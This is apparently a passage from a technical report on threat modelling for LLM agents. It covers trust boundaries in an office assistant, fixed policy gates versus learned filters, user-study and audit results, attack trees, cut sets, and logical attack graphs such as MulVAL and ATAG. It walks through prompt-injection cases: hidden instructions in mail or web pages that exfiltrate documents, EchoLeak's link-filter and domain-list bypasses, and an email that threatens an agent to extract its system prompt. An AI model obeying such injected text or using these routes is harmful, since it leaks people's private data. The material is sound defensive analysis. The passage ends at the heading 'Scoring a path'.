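The percentages don't show what share of all attacks depend on semantic gaps, because the researchers chose the incidents and removed those in which no check passed. The exclusion rule is also slightly unclear, because they excluded memory-safety flaws but mention memory corruption among the incidents they kept. The incidents come from operating systems, cloud services, business software, network devices and software supply chains, so applying the result to agents is an inference, though a reasonable one.

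The SolarWinds attack shows why it matters where a gap begins. Attackers with access to the company's build server replaced source files just before compilation, so SolarWinds compiled and signed the tampered program itself. About 18,000 organisations installed the affected updates. A stricter signature check by customers would not have helped, because the signature was genuine. Kim and colleagues place the control at the build, where an independent rebuild from the original source would have produced a program that differed from the signed one.

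The same thing could happen with the office assistant's memory. If the harness accepts a note at B6 only when the assistant wrote it, a planted note would pass, because the assistant did write it. A control at B5 would work better, since the harness still knows at that point which outside text was in the context.

### Fixed code, learned filters and human approval

A company could restrict outgoing email at B8 in three ways. Fixed code could allow only emails to recipients on a list. A learned filter, which is a model trained or prompted to recognise attacks, could read each email and estimate whether it leaks information. Or the employee could approve each email before it goes out.

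Brauchler argues that learned filters, which he groups under "guardrails", are not security boundaries, because they work statistically and attackers will eventually bypass every one. He keeps them as an extra layer behind firmer controls. In his example, a user asks an assistant about the weather, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and that the assistant should buy 100 copies of a book. An assistant that can make purchases may buy them. He would take the purchasing tool away from any model that has read the service's reply, so that preventing the purchase doesn't depend on a filter catching the instruction.

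Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, present a theorem about systems that receive instructions and data in a single stream of tokens and tell them apart by content alone. They claim that for any learned classifier in such a system, some text exists that the system has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. The intuition is that a filter that sees only text cannot verify who wrote it. If it would accept a certain passage from the developer, an attacker who can reproduce that passage and its surroundings can get it accepted too.

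The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that an attacker can imitate whatever the classifier looks for. A filter that rejected everything would be impossible to fool, but nobody could use it. The theorem also does not quantify the probability, which could be tiny. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that filters can lower attack rates and that not every system will be compromised. Their claim is about guarantees, and it is convincing for a company that needs one.

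They recommend a fixed policy check instead of a filter. This check, of a kind that Chen and colleagues also favour, is a gate that allows or denies each action the model proposes. Persuasive text has no effect on the gate, so it blocks every action the policy denies, provided that the code is correct and every action passes through it. The gate does not stop harmful actions that the policy allows, and they accept that it is necessary but not sufficient for overall safety.

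The main objection is that fixed rules are hard to write and miss some flows. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) offers evidence on both points from agents that use tools through MCP. Liu built two controllers, a central runtime and a separate gateway, that enforce the same eight rules. In a scripted test, both blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu also designed the test around the properties the rules protect, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code implements the rules correctly.

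Results were more mixed in runs with live models. With one DeepSeek model, attackers reached four goals without a controller and none with one, and the controllers blocked all ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal. They also blocked 40 other calls, mostly because a date, title, city or channel name differed from the benchmark's reference solution. In a second experiment, on tasks without an attack, agents succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without a controller, but only 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the runtime.

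Liu later checked 241 blocked writes from the two experiments and found only one that would have had the same effect as the reference action, so most refusals had nothing to do with formatting. But a write that differs from the reference, such as a meeting with a different title, isn't necessarily a mistake. A real company would also have no reference solution to derive its permissions from, so its rules would probably fit the work less well.

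Some flows bypass the rules entirely. Liu tested three kinds of fixed control by running prescribed sequences of calls against real MCP servers. The first checks permission for each call. The second, a session budget, blocks all outbound data once the agent has read a secret. The third uses handles, which are references that let the model pass data to an approved destination without reading it.

| What the agent does | Permission per call | Session budget | Handles |
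|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sends a labelled secret to a permitted web address | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sends a secret it already knows as plain text | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| Copies a secret that nobody has labelled | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Sends a harmless note after reading a secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

No column has the right outcome in every row. Permission checks miss a secret that travels as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. The budget stops more leaks, but only by stopping harmless work too. All three fail if the label on the data is missing or wrong. In the office, a list of permitted recipients at B8 would stop the assistant from emailing strangers, but not from sending one supplier another supplier's prices.

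The third question of the test therefore has to name the breach that the control is meant to stop. A recipient list reliably stops mail to strangers, but it doesn't stop the wrong text from going to a permitted supplier. A learned filter may be the best automatic control available against that second breach. It makes the boundary less likely to fail, but it doesn't change the answer to the third question to "no".

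### Whether people notice

A person can judge content that fixed rules miss, provided the approval window shows what will happen. Brauchler gives the example of a window that shows a friend request for approval while the model's actual call transfers money. The MCP clients that made users scroll sideways to read long values had a milder version of this problem.

Human approval helps only to the extent that the person can tell requests caused by an attack from legitimate ones. In one of Liu's scripted configurations, which relied on simpler checks and an operator who approved every request, 11 of the 18 attacks succeeded. When the operator declined every high-risk request, only three succeeded, but completed legitimate tasks fell from 24 to 14 out of 25.

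In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice when an agent is working against them. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI daily or frequently. Each person worked with agents in three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, answering mail, booking a trip and writing a medical report. Every scenario contained an attack. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden instruction in a CV changed the ranking. In the mail task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the message.

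The participants didn't know that the study was about attacks. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that measure, 8.6% of people who saw a single disclaimer at the start noticed something, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack. This figure seems to be for the disclaimer group, because the paper elsewhere compares it with 17.2% for the alert.

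The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. The paper also classes 85 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, which is higher than any of the three rates, so the rates may count tasks rather than people. On any of these readings, most people still missed most of the attacks.

The study did not test approval of individual actions, which might make people more attentive. On the other hand, the interrupting alert makes people look better at this than they would be with a real product, which would first need a way to recognise suspicious output. The alert also helped much more in the web search task, where it raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%, than in the mail task, where it raised it from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues think this is because a search result is easier to check than a mail exchange.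 If so, approval at B8 would work best when it is rare and easy to judge, for instance through a window that appears only for a new outside recipient and shows the address and the full text.

### What code audits and attack tests have found

Even a well-chosen fixed control can fail because of an ordinary programming error. Zhang and colleagues audited one agent, OpenClaw, for such errors in the software around the model. They sorted the errors into five categories: prompt handling, execution of tools and plugins, permission and isolation, network communication, and authentication and authorisation. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and can use its shell, files, browser and stored credentials.

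OpenClaw had 602 published security advisories between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. The researchers could recover the vulnerable code for 446 of them, of which 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which a caller gets past a permission check. This class matters for the office assistant because B1 counts as not exploitable only if its login works. Another flaw let a folder's name into the system prompt, a flow an analyst could easily leave off a boundary list.

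They also wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on the older advisories, and tested them on the 217 newer ones. The rules raised the share of advisories detected from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. An advisory counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, which is a generous standard.

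On the current version of OpenClaw, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 matched the pattern the rule described. None of the six came from the rules that produced the most findings, so the share across all findings could be even lower. Matching a pattern also doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the code. A long list of scanner findings is therefore weak evidence that a boundary is exploitable until somebody has checked the findings.

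In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested agents as they ran instead of examining code. They compared eight agent designs using the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences in results would come from the design. The agents worked on 91 research questions over several turns while the researchers gradually introduced attacks from 14 classes, each aimed at a particular trust boundary, such as memory, planning or tool use. A run counted as a break if its record showed, for example, a forbidden tool call, an action on the wrong person's authority, or an attacker's goal in the agent's plan.

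The mean break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Designs with wider access to tools, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools broke more often. The most successful attacks were running up the victim's costs (0.62), confusing the agent about whose authority it was using (0.54) and poisoning the documents it retrieved (0.47). Switching off lasting memory in two of the designs reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. This fits the verdicts on B5 and B6.

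However, some of the results contradict each other. The paper reports an average break rate below 0.20 for direct prompt injection across the designs, but it also marks all eight designs as exposed, which by its own rule requires a rate of at least 0.30 in each. For confusion about authority, it marks only one design as exposed, so the other seven must have rates below 0.30. The average could then be no higher than about 0.39 even if the exposed design failed every time, yet the paper reports 0.54. The finding that design matters when the model is held fixed is plausible, but the rates for individual attack classes are unreliable.

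### Grades of evidence for a verdict

An analyst who marks a boundary "exploitable" should record the evidence, which falls into one of four grades. The weakest is an argument from the design alone, in which the answer to all three questions is yes. The second is a flaw found in the code, such as a missing permission check. The third is an attack that somebody has triggered in a test, as when attackers reached the four goals through the DeepSeek model. The strongest is an incident in which a real attacker exploited the boundary, as happened with Log4Shell.

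A higher grade of evidence isn't always more informative about the system being evaluated. An incident proves that an attack was practical, but perhaps on another product or an older version. A test on the company's own assistant may be more relevant if the record includes the version, the attacker model and the number of attempts. A test that triggers one boundary doesn't confirm a whole attack path.

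A single success proves that an attack is possible, but a failure may only mean that the attack was badly made, so negative results need more care. In Liu's second experiment, the attacker's text reached three models in nearly every session, but none of them attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 conclusive cases, even without a controller. Statistically, this puts the success rate of those attacks on those tasks below about 2%. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adapting, although Liu allowed one revision of each failed attack.

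All eight verdicts for the office assistant are inferred from its design. To test B2, the analyst could send the employee an email that asks the assistant to forward a harmless marked document to an outside test account, then have the employee request a summary of the day's mail. If the document arrives, the verdicts on B2 and B8 both rise to "triggered in a test". If it doesn't, both boundaries remain exploitable on the design argument, because the company has no control at either and a differently worded email might work.

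## Tracing attack paths by hand

Six of the office assistant's eight boundaries count as exploitable, but an outsider still needs several crossings that work together to get one of the company's internal documents. An analyst can look for such combinations by working forward from the entry points or backward from the harm.

Forward tracing starts with text the attacker controls, such as an email arriving over B2, and follows what it can influence. Once the text is in the model's context, it can influence every tool call the model makes. The analyst follows each call until the path reaches a harm or a dead end. This can turn up harms that nobody had listed. For example, the attacker might have the assistant send the purchasing team a false price in the employee's name. However, the branches multiply quickly, and many are dead ends.

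Backward tracing starts with the harm, such as a confidential price list in the attacker's hands. The list must have left over B7 or B8, and before that the assistant must have read it over B4. The model must also have followed an instruction to send it, which this attacker could only have supplied through hostile text in a mail (B2), a web page (B3) or a stored note (B6). If it was a note, the assistant must have written it (B5) in an earlier session, after reading a mail or a web page. Backward tracing wastes little time on harmless flows, but it only finds paths to harms the analyst thought to list. It makes sense to trace in both directions, because a path to a listed harm that turns up in only one indicates a mistake in the other.

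### Eight ways to steal a document

For each step, the analyst records the crossing, the attacker's means, the precondition and the control that the step meets. Dehghantanha labels the arrows of a threat graph with much the same information. One path to the price list looks like this:

| Crossing | Attacker's means | Precondition | Control met |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2: mail enters the context | A mail with hidden instructions | The employee asks for something that makes the assistant open the mail | None |
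| B4: the price list enters the context | The instructions tell the model to search for it | The model follows them, and the employee may read the list | Only staff can write documents |
| B8: a mail leaves | The instructions name the attacker's address | The model includes the list in the mail | None |

The control at B4 stops outsiders from planting text in documents, but this attack only requires reading one. The assistant reads the document with the employee's own rights, so the attacker breaks no rule at B4. B4 is therefore on the path even though it doesn't count as exploitable.

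The attacker can enter by mail or web page, leave by web request or mail, and go directly or through memory, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths:

| Entry and route | Exit by web request | Exit by mail |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, direct | B2, B4, B7 | B2, B4, B8 |
| Web page, direct | B3, B4, B7 | B3, B4, B8 |
| Mail, through memory | B2, B5, B6, B4, B7 | B2, B5, B6, B4, B8 |
| Web page, through memory | B3, B5, B6, B4, B7 | B3, B5, B6, B4, B8 |

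All eight paths depend on reading the document over B4, but this step can happen at a different point from the one shown in the table. For example, an employee might ask about the price list first and open the hostile mail afterwards, while the list is still in the context. The paths through memory need two more steps, but they let the attacker wait for a later session.

### Attack trees and cut sets

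When there are more than a few paths, an attack tree records them more compactly than a list. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the steps towards it in child nodes. An OR node needs only one of its children, and an AND node needs all of them. In his example, the goal is to open a safe. The root is an OR node because the attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or install it badly beforehand. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination in it.

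The tree for the theft of a document from the office assistant looks like this in words:

- **Root: the attacker obtains an internal document** (AND)
  - Hostile text reaches the context (OR)
    - It arrives in the current session (OR)
      - by mail (B2)
      - by web page (B3)
    - It arrives through memory (AND)
      - an earlier session read it by mail (B2) or web page (B3)
      - the assistant stored it in a note (B5)
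      - the current session loads the note (B6)
  - The assistant reads the document (B4)
  - The document leaves (OR)
    - in a web request (B7)
    - in a mail (B8)

There are four ways for the text to arrive, one way to read the document and two ways out, which again gives eight paths. A plain AND node doesn't show order, so the analyst has to record separately that the assistant writes the note before a later session loads it.

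Analysts can attach values to the lowest nodes and pass them upward. If the value is "possible" or "impossible", an OR node is possible if any child is, and an AND node only if all its children are. If the value is the attacker's cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the sum of its children. Schneier uses costs to test a countermeasure for a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay raises that bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to threaten the person is then cheaper. A control on one branch can't raise the attacker's cost by more than the gap to the next-cheapest branch. In the office, a filter that makes hostile mail difficult to write gains little if a hostile web page is still easy to write.

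A cut set is a set of boundaries whose closure breaks every known path to the harm. The analyst reads it off the tree from the root down: blocking an AND node takes only one blocked child, while blocking an OR node takes all of them. The office tree has three cut sets that contain no unnecessary boundary:

- B4 alone
- B2 and B3, provided that nobody has already planted a note
- B7 and B8

Closing B2 and B8 also takes two controls, but a web page could still make the assistant leak the document in a web request, so the pair isn't a cut set. B5 and B6 appear in none of the three because the direct paths don't use memory.

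The root's three children match what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": exposure to malicious text, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would stop the attack, but some are more practical to remove than others. To close B4 without giving up document search, the company could withhold documents from any session that has read outside text. It would also have to block outside text in any session that has read documents, and treat notes based on outside text as outside text. The employee could then no longer ask the assistant to compare a supplier's mail with the contract. To close B2 and B3, the assistant would have to either read no outside text or reliably recognise hostile instructions in it, which no current filter can do.

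That leaves the exits. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method that works backward from business harms, examined a similar case. A developer runs the agent OpenClaw, which answers customer support mail for a booking platform, and a malicious customer wants other customers' data. The attacker has to achieve two objectives: manipulate the model and get the data out. The likelihood of an objective is that of its easiest method, and the likelihood of the whole attack is that of its harder objective:

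likelihood of the attack = the minimum over objectives of (the maximum over methods)

With no added controls, both objectives were highly likely and the risk was "very high", with a score of 9. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access blocked one route for sending data out, but the score stayed at 9 because two others remained. The agent could still send mail from outside the container, and the developer's Telegram app automatically loaded images in the agent's replies, whose addresses can carry data. Only a list of permitted recipients together with a filter that removed addresses from replies reduced the likelihood of every route to "low" and the risk score to 3. The likelihood of manipulating the model stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' mail.

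This is a good argument for putting controls at the exits, though the scores come from expert judgement and not from attacks on the agent. Van hamme and colleagues note that the formula may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact. The formula can also overestimate the risk, because it takes the minimum of the steps' likelihoods. If two steps are independent and each works half the time, both work a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a half. Their tree also doesn't list access to the data as a separate objective. It should have its own branch, as in the office tree, so that the analyst asks whether the agent needs that access at all.

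Working backward from a harm can also reveal harms that need no attacker. In the same deployment, the model could corrupt many customers' records during a routine request by writing a database update that lacks the condition limiting it to one booking. Forward tracing would miss this harm because no entry point is involved. A read-only database account reduced the risk from 6 to 3.

### Ranking risks in a healthcare system

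Nagaraja and Bahsi used attack trees to prioritize risks to a hypothetical healthcare assistant. They started with three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access. The published tree covers the first goal and divides it into prompt injection, poor session management, orchestrator errors, model tampering, and interception of the web session.

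They describe each attack in three phases: the precondition (what must already be true), the execution (the attack itself), and the impact (the resulting harm). For indirect prompt injection, the precondition might be that the system accepts text from an outside translation service without checking it. The execution is a hidden instruction in that text, and the impact is a recommendation for a drug the patient shouldn't take. Splitting attacks this way shows which ones share a precondition. Poisoning an outside knowledge base also depends on unchecked text from third parties, so one control could interrupt both attacks.

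The researchers then rated each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and mixing up two patients' information 3 × 3 = 9. For likelihood, they used the most plausible path rather than an average over all paths, which is sensible because an attacker can choose the easiest one.

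The scores depend heavily on judgement. Raising the likelihood of unauthorised procedures from 3 to 4 would give that risk the same score as medication advice. The likelihood score of 4 for misdiagnosis is also doubtful. Nagaraja and Bahsi justify it by saying that direct prompt injection requires only ordinary user access. But a patient who types a misleading prompt would mostly affect their own advice, and reaching somebody else's session takes a hijacked account, an intercepted connection or something similar. Their tree includes this precondition, but the score seems to leave it out. They plan to have clinicians and security practitioners check the results.

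*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds trees for all three goals and adds a sequential AND node, which records that some steps must come before others. This node would settle the order of B5 and B6 in the office tree. The trees also include defences, each attached to the step it makes harder. To estimate how easy each step is, the paper replaces the 1-to-5 likelihood scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating software flaws. It found that different kinds of attack often converge on a few dominant paths and shared choke points, where a single defence affects many paths. CVSS makes the scores easier to compare with those of ordinary software flaws, but scoring still requires judgement. Many attacks on language models have no published vulnerability with a score to borrow, so Nagaraja and Bahsi supplied their own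 assumptions for those steps.

### Finding paths that nobody has thought of

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody put into it. Schneier suggests giving it to another person to extend, several times over a few months if necessary, and admits that an attack could always have been forgotten. Software can enumerate paths once someone has described the system formally, but that description can have gaps too. Lists of known attack patterns help when tracing paths by hand.

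Dehghantanha describes five reference paths, which according to the survey cover the majority of observed exploits. They make a reasonable checklist for the office assistant:

| Reference path | How it works | Does the office assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| P1: direct prompt to tool misuse | The attacker types a request that leads to a harmful tool call | No, outsiders can't log in |
| P2: indirect content to tool | Instructions in a fetched page, file or mail lead to a tool call | Yes, the four direct paths |
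| P3: cross-tool pivot | The agent's use of one tool prepares an attack through another | Yes, the four memory paths, if memory counts as a tool |
| P4: index poisoning | Text planted in a searchable collection affects later answers | No, outsiders can't write documents |
| P5: multi-agent hop | One compromised agent passes hostile instructions to others | No, there is only one agent |

Placing the memory paths under P3 is a judgement call, although Dehghantanha also links attacks on memory to that pattern. If the assistant searched its notes the way it searches documents, P4 would fit about as well. The reasons in the "no" rows are more useful than the labels because they show which assumptions about the attacker or the design the analysis depends on. The analyst can use them to see which paths would open if, for example, the company let suppliers upload documents.

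*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) offers a procedure for finding paths instead of a list. Schneider, who assesses agent systems for companies, divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. In the office, B1 to B4 fall under input, B5 and B6 under memory, and B7 and B8 under tool execution. No boundary on the office list falls under planning, and the office agent has no other agents to communicate with.

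The method has eight steps in three phases. In the discovery phase, the analyst maps the system to the zones, lists the entry points in each, and follows a concrete attack from every entry point through the zones. At each stage, the analyst asks what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what would happen if those controls failed. In the second phase, the analyst turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees and chooses controls for their nodes. Schneider writes the goal at the root of each tree as a story with a person, an aim, and a consequence, to keep it from being vague. For the office, this might be: "As an outside supplier, I want the assistant to send me the price list, so that I can undercut a competitor."

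In the final phase, the analyst tries to defeat the chosen controls. Suppose the company stores a cryptographic fingerprint of an MCP tool's approved description to detect later changes. Schneider asks what happens if the tool's owner changes what the tool does but not its description. The fingerprint still matches, so isolation and limits on outgoing traffic have to stop the attack by themselves. The analyst also checks every type of session for Willison's trifecta.

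The zones make it easy to see that an email read in one part of the system can matter in another. But the participants still have to choose the scenarios and decide which are serious enough for a tree. Schneider developed the method in consulting work and reports no test of whether it finds more paths than other methods do.

Schneider also connects the tree's nodes to AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. An OWASP comparison published in May 2026 found eight areas where the standard lacked a recommended control or covered it only partly. Schneider observes that these gaps lie mainly at the boundaries between zones. A later release narrowed several of them, but a certified agent could still have an open attack path, so certification doesn't replace tracing.

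### EchoLeak, crossing by crossing

EchoLeak was an attack path in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and that there was no evidence that real attackers had exploited it. The attacker had no account at the victim's company and only had to send an employee an email.

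*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. When the path is rewritten as a boundary record, it has five crossings, and an assumption failed at each one.

| Crossing | Control | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside mail gets past screening | A classifier for injected instructions | Hostile instructions look as if they address an AI. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the employee. |
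| The mail enters the context | None, since retrieval selects text by its relevance to the question | A stranger's mail will rarely be relevant. This one covered many everyday office topics. |
| The outside text directs the use of internal data | None that separated the two | The model uses internal data only in the employee's interest. |
| The answer reaches the chat window | A filter that removes outside links and images | The filter recognises every way of writing a link. It missed some. |
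| The browser loads an image whose address contains the data | A list of permitted domains | A permitted domain won't pass data on. A Microsoft Teams service fetched outside addresses on request. |

The mail also included an instruction not to mention it as a source, so it was not safe to assume that the employee would see where an answer came from. Ravia calls the third crossing an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. Copilot was again a confused deputy, using the employee's access on a stranger's behalf.

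"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click on anything, but the attack path still required them to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. Reddy and Gujral assume in their attacker model that the employee sometimes uses Copilot.

Repairing any single control in the table would have blocked this path, but the attack might still have succeeded by another. The researchers found several notations that the link filter missed. Before they found the Teams service, they had also found a way past the list of permitted domains through SharePoint, although it required the employee to accept an invitation. In an attack tree, bypassing the link filter and bypassing the domain list would each be an OR node with several children, and a repair that blocked only one child would not stop an attacker from using another.

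Schneider uses EchoLeak to argue that a STRIDE review of each component can find every part acceptable and still miss the attack, because every step works as designed. The argument holds for the third crossing, which no review of a single component would have revealed. It is less convincing for the link filter, which failed at its own job, and the Teams service, which relayed data to addresses that the list of permitted domains was meant to block. A careful review of those two parts could have found both flaws, but only tracing the path would have shown that together they let a stranger steal internal files by sending an email.

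The severity ratings also involved judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from the agent's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's computers might have had no record of it. An analyst who plans to monitor an exit should therefore record which machine sends the request.

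EchoLeak also shows a weakness in the office list. Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the data left through the answer it showed the employee. The office analyst left the assistant's reply off the list because the employee is allowed to read everything in it. That reasoning holds only if the office assistant shows its replies as plain text. If the window loaded images automatically, the reply would be another exit, with four more paths leading to it, and closing B7 and B8 would no longer be enough. The analyst should therefore note next to the list that the eight paths assume plain-text replies.

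## Generating attack graphs from a formal model of the system

An analyst can write down the parts of the system and the known ways to attack them, then have a program work out the combinations of attack steps instead of doing it by hand. The program will find every way to combine the listed attacks, but it won't find new kinds of attack.

### Facts, rules and an engine

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes such a program for company networks. It takes as input facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. A fact describes one feature of the particular network, such as a known flaw in a program on the web server, or a firewall setting that lets internet traffic reach that server. A rule gives the consequence of certain conditions. For example, if a program has a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can reach it over the network, then the attacker can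 run code on that machine with the program's rights.

The engine applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. It then checks what the attacker could read or change against the company's policy and reports every access the policy doesn't allow.

In one of the paper's examples, an outsider takes over the web server, uses it to reach the file server, and replaces program files stored there. When an employee runs one of those programs on a workstation, the attacker gains access to the project plan on that machine. Each rule describes only one step of this attack, and the engine connects the steps because the conclusion of one rule is a condition of the next.

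Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one led to a policy violation. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and only trusted users had accounts. The administrators could therefore patch a single library and avoid a reboot.

The theft of a document from the office assistant takes four rules:

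```
hostile(context) :- outsiderWrites(Source), enters(Source, context).
hostile(memory)  :- hostile(context), writes(context, memory).
hostile(context) :- hostile(memory), enters(memory, context).
leaks(document)  :- hostile(context), enters(document, context), exit(Channel).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a capitalised word can stand for anything that fits. Under the first rule, the context may contain hostile text if outsiders can write to some source and that source enters the context. The analyst adds nine facts: outsiders write mail and web pages; mail, web pages, memory and documents enter the context; the context writes to memory; and web requests and outgoing mail are exits. From these, the engine derives that the context and memory may contain hostile text and that the document can leak.

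To test a control, the analyst deletes a fact from the model and runs the engine again. The engine still derives the leak, through a web request, when only the outgoing mail exit is deleted, but not when both exits are deleted.

*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the engine can also show which facts and rules led to a conclusion. A graph of these derivations is a **logical attack graph**. It has one node for each fact, each use of a rule and each conclusion. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, like an AND node in an attack tree, while a conclusion needs only one rule that leads to it, like an OR node.

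### Why logical graphs stay small

Earlier tools built **state graphs**, in which each node describes everything the attacker has gained so far. If the attacker may or may not have each of 20 possible gains, there are 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million. A logical graph needs only 20 nodes for the same gains, plus nodes for the facts and rules. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that an early state-based tool ran into this exponential growth on networks of moderate size. A logical graph grows only polynomially with the size of the network. On an ordinary PC in 2005, MulVAL's engine analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

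This efficiency depends on an assumption called monotonicity. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* defines it as one successful exploit never destroying the precondition of another, so the attacker never has to backtrack. The engine can then treat everything the attacker gains as permanent and ignore the order of the steps.

The assumption that attackers never lose capabilities they have gained fits networks better than agents. Under Liu's session budget, for example, an agent that reads a secret can no longer send data out. A monotonic engine would still combine "the agent can read the secret" with "the agent can send web requests" and report a leak that the budget prevents. A false alarm is safer than a missed path, but the graph doesn't show the protection that the budget provides.

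MulVAL can also check for attacks that depend on undiscovered flaws. It adds a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn and checks whether the policy still holds. For a network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds when testing one flaw at a time and 273 seconds when testing every pair. Analysts could do the same for agents by following Brauchler's suggestion to imagine that an attacker has replaced the model, without waiting for a published attack on that model.

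### Extending the rules to several agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. An analyst describes the application with these facts:

| Fact | What it states |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | Which agent receives the user's request and which delivers the result |
| `hacl` | One agent communicates directly with another |
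| `dataFlow` | Information passes between two agents indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service |
| `execCode` | An agent has a certain tool |
| `llmEngine` | Which language model an agent uses |
| `vulExists` | A known attack works on that model |
| `missingGuardrail` | An agent lacks a safeguard, such as input sanitisation |

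For ordinary software, MulVAL could take known flaws from public databases. No equivalent existed for attacks on language models, so the team started one, the LLM vulnerability database. At publication it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the type of weakness and, where the source reports it, the attack success rate. One record describes an attack in which a poisoned file in a searchable collection makes a version of Llama 3 disclose sensitive information, with a success rate of 64%.

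### The trip planner, step by step

The first test application plans holidays with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The city agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The research agent gathers information from the web, and the itinerary agent turns it into a plan.

In the test attack, a user asks for a cultural trip to Palermo. The attacker adds a line to the request that tells the application to prefer a certain travel blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a bar as one of the best in Palermo, but gives coordinates in the Austrian Alps. The research agent reads the page and passes the recommendation on, and the itinerary agent sends the traveller to the Alps.

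ATAG derives this attack in three steps:

| Earlier conclusion needed | Facts needed | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | The city agent receives the request; it uses GPT-4o-mini; malicious link injection works on that model; the agent doesn't sanitise its input | The city agent is vulnerable to prompt injection |
| The city agent is vulnerable to prompt injection | The city agent sends its output to the research agent; the research agent uses GPT-4o-mini; attackers can induce malicious external interactions in that model; the agent has internet access | The research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency |
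| The research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency | The research agent sends its output to the itinerary agent; the itinerary agent uses GPT-4o-mini; malicious retrieved content works on that model; the agent delivers the result | The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation |

The path uses 12 facts, and removing any one of them from the graph breaks the path. The first step also requires the attacker to change someone else's request, which the outsider in the office example couldn't do. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would do it.

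### The email responder

The second application answers important emails. An orchestrator assigns work to four other agents, which fetch the mail, categorize it, rank it by urgency and write replies. The attacker only sends emails.

In the first email, the attacker threatens the sorting agent with termination and tells it to include its system prompt in its output. The drafting agent then sends the prompt to the attacker in a reply. The attacker now knows how the application works and sends a second email disguised as an urgent task, requesting the subject, sender and first 50 characters of recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential". The drafting agent replies with this information.

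For this case, ATAG's graph contains six conclusions: prompt injection at the orchestrator, a malicious fetch, manipulation through stress, wrong sorting, a leaked system prompt and leaked mail data.

### Scoring a path

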